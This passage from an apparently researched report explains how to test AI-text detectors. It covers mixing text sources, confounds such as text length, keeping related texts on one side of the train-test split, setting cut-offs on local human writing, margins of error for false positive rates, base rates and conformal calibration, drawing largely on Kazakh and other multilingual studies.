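The texts should be of the kind the detector will check, and from several sources, so that the habits of one website aren't mistaken for features of human writing in general. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, used at least two sources for each of eight domains, such as medicine and news. They also took equal numbers of training texts from each domain, because detectors trained mainly on one domain did poorly on the others.

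Student writing is the hardest kind to collect from the web. Ozaman read 13 of the Kazakh educational passages after two rounds of cleaning and found only six sound. Faults in the whole sample included truncated passages and text that read like machine translation.

### Generating the machine texts

The machine texts should come from the models that students use now, with prompts like the ones students write. A single fixed prompt produces texts that start alike, as happened with the Telugu essays in *IndicDetect*. Ozaman's models wrote from a title, continued the first 50 words of a human passage, polished human text, translated from Russian and rewrote machine text to make it seem more human. The test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts.

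The human and machine texts then need to be cleaned in the same way and checked for differences unrelated to authorship. In the Kazakh data, the median machine text had 153 words and the median human text had 175. This probably helped teach the detector to treat short texts as machine-written, because at its default cut-off it flagged 24.4% of human passages that Ozaman had cut to 50 words. Digits were another clue, appearing in 86% of the human test passages and 28% of the machine ones.

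A simple classifier can show how easy a dataset is. Ozaman trained one on 23 surface measures, such as the rate of punctuation marks and the spread of sentence lengths, and it reached an AUC of 0.979. The fine-tuned detector's AUC of 0.998 is therefore less impressive than it looks. If a simple classifier comes close to the detector, the dataset probably has the same kind of flaw as the arXiv abstracts.

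Somebody should also check that the models did what the prompt asked, which ChatGPT often did not do with the Serbian thesis abstracts.

### Keeping related texts together

All pieces of a document and any AI versions of it belong on the same side of the split between training and test data, to avoid the leak that probably raised the Urdu scores. Texts by the same author also belong together, because a detector will mostly be used on text by writers who are not in its training data. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* also keeps each group of passages on similar topics on one side. It does not separate websites, however, so its results may not hold for text from a new site.

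A university that buys a ready-made detector does not have to train it, but still needs two separate sets of human-written texts, one for choosing the cut-off and one for measuring the false positive rate. If it used the same set for both, the measured rate would be the rate it had aimed for.

Some test texts should come from model families that the detector was not trained on. Ozaman's detector detected at least 96.8% of the texts from each of six widely used models, including two it was not trained on. But those two were Google's Gemma models, which are built on the same technology as the Gemini models it was trained on. It detected only 47.1% of the texts by KazLLM and 62.7% of those by Sherkala, two versions of Llama adapted to Kazakh. If a local university or company has built a model for the language, the test should include it.

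Testing on unfamiliar kinds of text matters for the same reason. A detector trained only on news and encyclopedia articles may perform differently on personal essays.

Text that a person wrote and AI refined needs a separate test, and testers need to decide whether to count it as AI-written. The Kazakh detector flagged 7.7% of human passages that a model had polished and 82.5% of passages that a person had begun and a model had continued. If a university allows polishing, the 7.7% are false positives, but if it bans polishing, the detector missed the other 92.3%.

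### Setting the cut-off on local text

A cut-off set on one collection of human writing often fails on another. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram's detector to flag 1% of human English benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English ones and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

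Setting a new cut-off with local human text can reduce the share of human writing that a detector wrongly flags. At its default cut-off, the Kazakh detector flagged 7.6% of the human test passages. Ozaman then set a new cut-off using 391 other human passages, and the rate fell to 0.8%. The detector still caught 98.8% of machine texts from the models it was trained on and 83.5% of those from the four other models.

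A new cut-off can't help a detector that doesn't separate human from machine text. When Ozaman adjusted five free English-trained detectors to flag 1% of human-written Kazakh texts, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine texts. A test should therefore report both the share of human texts flagged and the share of machine texts caught at the same cut-off.

### How many human texts a test needs

A false positive rate measured on a sample has a margin of error, which depends on the rate *p* and the number of human texts *n*. For a 95% confidence interval:

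margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Macko and Kopal used 250 human test texts for each language and domain. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of 250 human texts, its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 7.7%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 texts.

The formula works badly when there are very few errors. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false-flag rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. A detector that makes no mistakes on 300 human essays may still wrongly flag up to about 1% of human essays. Confirming a company's claim of one false flag in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human texts with no false flags.

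These figures also hold only if the texts are independent. They would not be if the university got its 1,520 texts by cutting 304 essays into five chunks each. If the errors on chunks of one essay have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the 1,520 chunks give about as much information as 507 independent texts. The margin of error on a 1% rate then grows from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. Counting essays or authors instead of chunks avoids overstating the sample size.

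An average over all texts can also hide poor results on one kind of writing. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) tested detectors on English text from eight kinds of source, including recipes, news and Reddit posts. A detector passed only if the upper confidence limit on its false positive rate was at most 1% for every source. With 1,000 human texts from a source, this allows at most four false flags. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 21 of 7,521 human texts overall (0.28%), but failed because its upper limit for one source was 1.44%. The university could run the same check on first-year essays, doctoral theses and texts in Gheg.

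### How often a flag is right

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of texts that are AI-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector catches 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 45 of the 900 human-written essays, so 90 of its 135 flags (67%) are correct. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags nine human-written essays, and 91% of its flags are correct.

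| AI-written share of texts | Flags that are right, at 5% false positives | Flags that are right, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 30% | 89% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

Many benchmarks have equal numbers of human and machine texts, as in the last row. This makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be in a class where few students cheat. Zhou and colleagues built a public website for their detector that lets users choose the false positive rate, but the default is 5%.

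Uncertainty about the false positive rate makes the share of correct flags uncertain too. If the university measured its 5% false positive rate on 250 essays and 10% of essays are AI-written, the share of correct flags could be between 56% and 81%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* does this calculation for the detector Ozaman released, which flagged 0.9% of human test passages. If 5% of submissions are AI-written, 82.9% of its flags would be correct, but only 62% would be if the false positive rate were 2.7%, the upper end of the margin of error.

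Nobody knows the base rate in advance, but the university can estimate it from the share of essays that the detector flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI texts caught − false positive rate)

If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and it flags 13.5% of a year's essays, the estimated share written by AI is (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. The estimate is only as reliable as the catch rate and the false-flag rate, and the catch rate is especially doubtful if students use different models or prompts from those in the test.

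### Methods that guarantee a limit

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the cut-off that guarantees a limit on the false positive rate. The method compares a new text's score with the scores of *m* human texts:

p = (1 + number of the human texts that score at least as high) ÷ (m + 1)

To keep false positives to 1%, the detector flags a text only if *p* is at most 0.01. Suppose the university has 199 old essays. If one of them scores at least as high as the new essay, *p* is 2 ÷ 200, or 0.01, and the detector flags the new essay. If three do, *p* is 0.02, which is too high to flag. If a person wrote the new essay and it comes from the same population as the old ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 200th, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top two and getting flagged. With fewer than 99 old essays, *p* can never be as low as 0.01, so the detector can't flag anything.

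The 1% limit is an average over the sets of old essays the university might have collected, and a particular set can give a higher rate. Janga and Zhan (2026) simulated how far the true rate strays from a 1% target in *How Short Is Too Short?*. The table gives the range that covered 95% of their runs.

| Human texts used to set the cut-off | True false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | No valid cut-off |
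| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

The guarantee also fails if the new texts differ from those used to set the cut-off. Janga and Zhan tested this in English. A Binoculars cut-off chosen to flag 5% of 200-token human passages flagged 29.4% of ten-token ones. With a separate cut-off for each length, the average rate was 5.0% at every length. But with a simpler statistical detector, a single cut-off for all 50-token passages flagged 13.2% of the human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few machine texts. None of their three detectors caught more than 59% of machine texts at any length up to 200 tokens.

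Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) say in *Reliably Bounding False Positives* that they were the first to use conformal calibration for AI-text detection. They also set a separate cut-off for each range of text lengths. One of their test collections, M4, covers seven languages, but they drew the 5,000 human texts for its cut-offs from the whole collection. A limit on false positives that holds for the mix can fail badly in one language.

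The clearest evidence of that failure comes from a different task, sorting news by topic in 16 African languages. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, used conformal calibration, aiming to keep the correct topic among a program's candidate labels for at least 90% of articles. With one cut-off for all languages, the average was 90.2%, but Somali reached only 77.5%. With a separate cut-off for each language, every language was between 89.1% and 91.0%.

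For a 10% error limit, 100 to 200 labelled texts per language are enough. A 1% limit needs many more because it depends on a handful of extreme scores, as the simulation by Janga and Zhan shows. Even texts in the right language can give misleading results. When Vangala and Vangala set the cut-offs on one official part of a collection of tweets and tested them on another, the result for Moroccan Arabic was 79.8% instead of 90%.

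The best evidence that local calibration works for AI-text detection outside English comes from Kazakh. Ozaman set eight combinations of statistical detector and scoring model to flag 1% of one group of human passages, and they flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of a new group of them. The best combination caught only half of the machine texts from the main four generators, so a detector with a guaranteed limit on false positives may still miss too many machine texts to be useful.

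### When the test data gets old

Four of the five detection studies in the first table used generators released by the end of 2025, and Macko and Kopal's eight models are much older than that. Their scores are weak evidence of how many texts by late-2026 models a detector would catch. Visokay and colleagues had the same problem in October 2026, when they had to estimate how much AI text their detectors miss in other languages using machine texts from 2023-era models. Ozaman included models from 2026, but mostly small or open versions rather than the ones students use most.

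Text from newer models may be harder to detect. Macko and Kopal cite tests in Czech and Slovak in which text by GPT-4 was harder to detect than text by GPT-3.5. This may not always hold, since a newer model's text can have obvious patterns of its own.

New generators affect the share of machine texts a detector catches, but not its false positive rate. That rate depends on the human texts, the detector and the cut-off, so the measured rate stays valid until the company updates the detector or people start to write differently. The university can therefore reuse the expensive part of the test, a dated and checked collection of human writing, for years. It could also keep its prompts and have each major new model write 250 essays from them. If the detector caught 90% of those essays, the margin of error would be 3.7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious decline.
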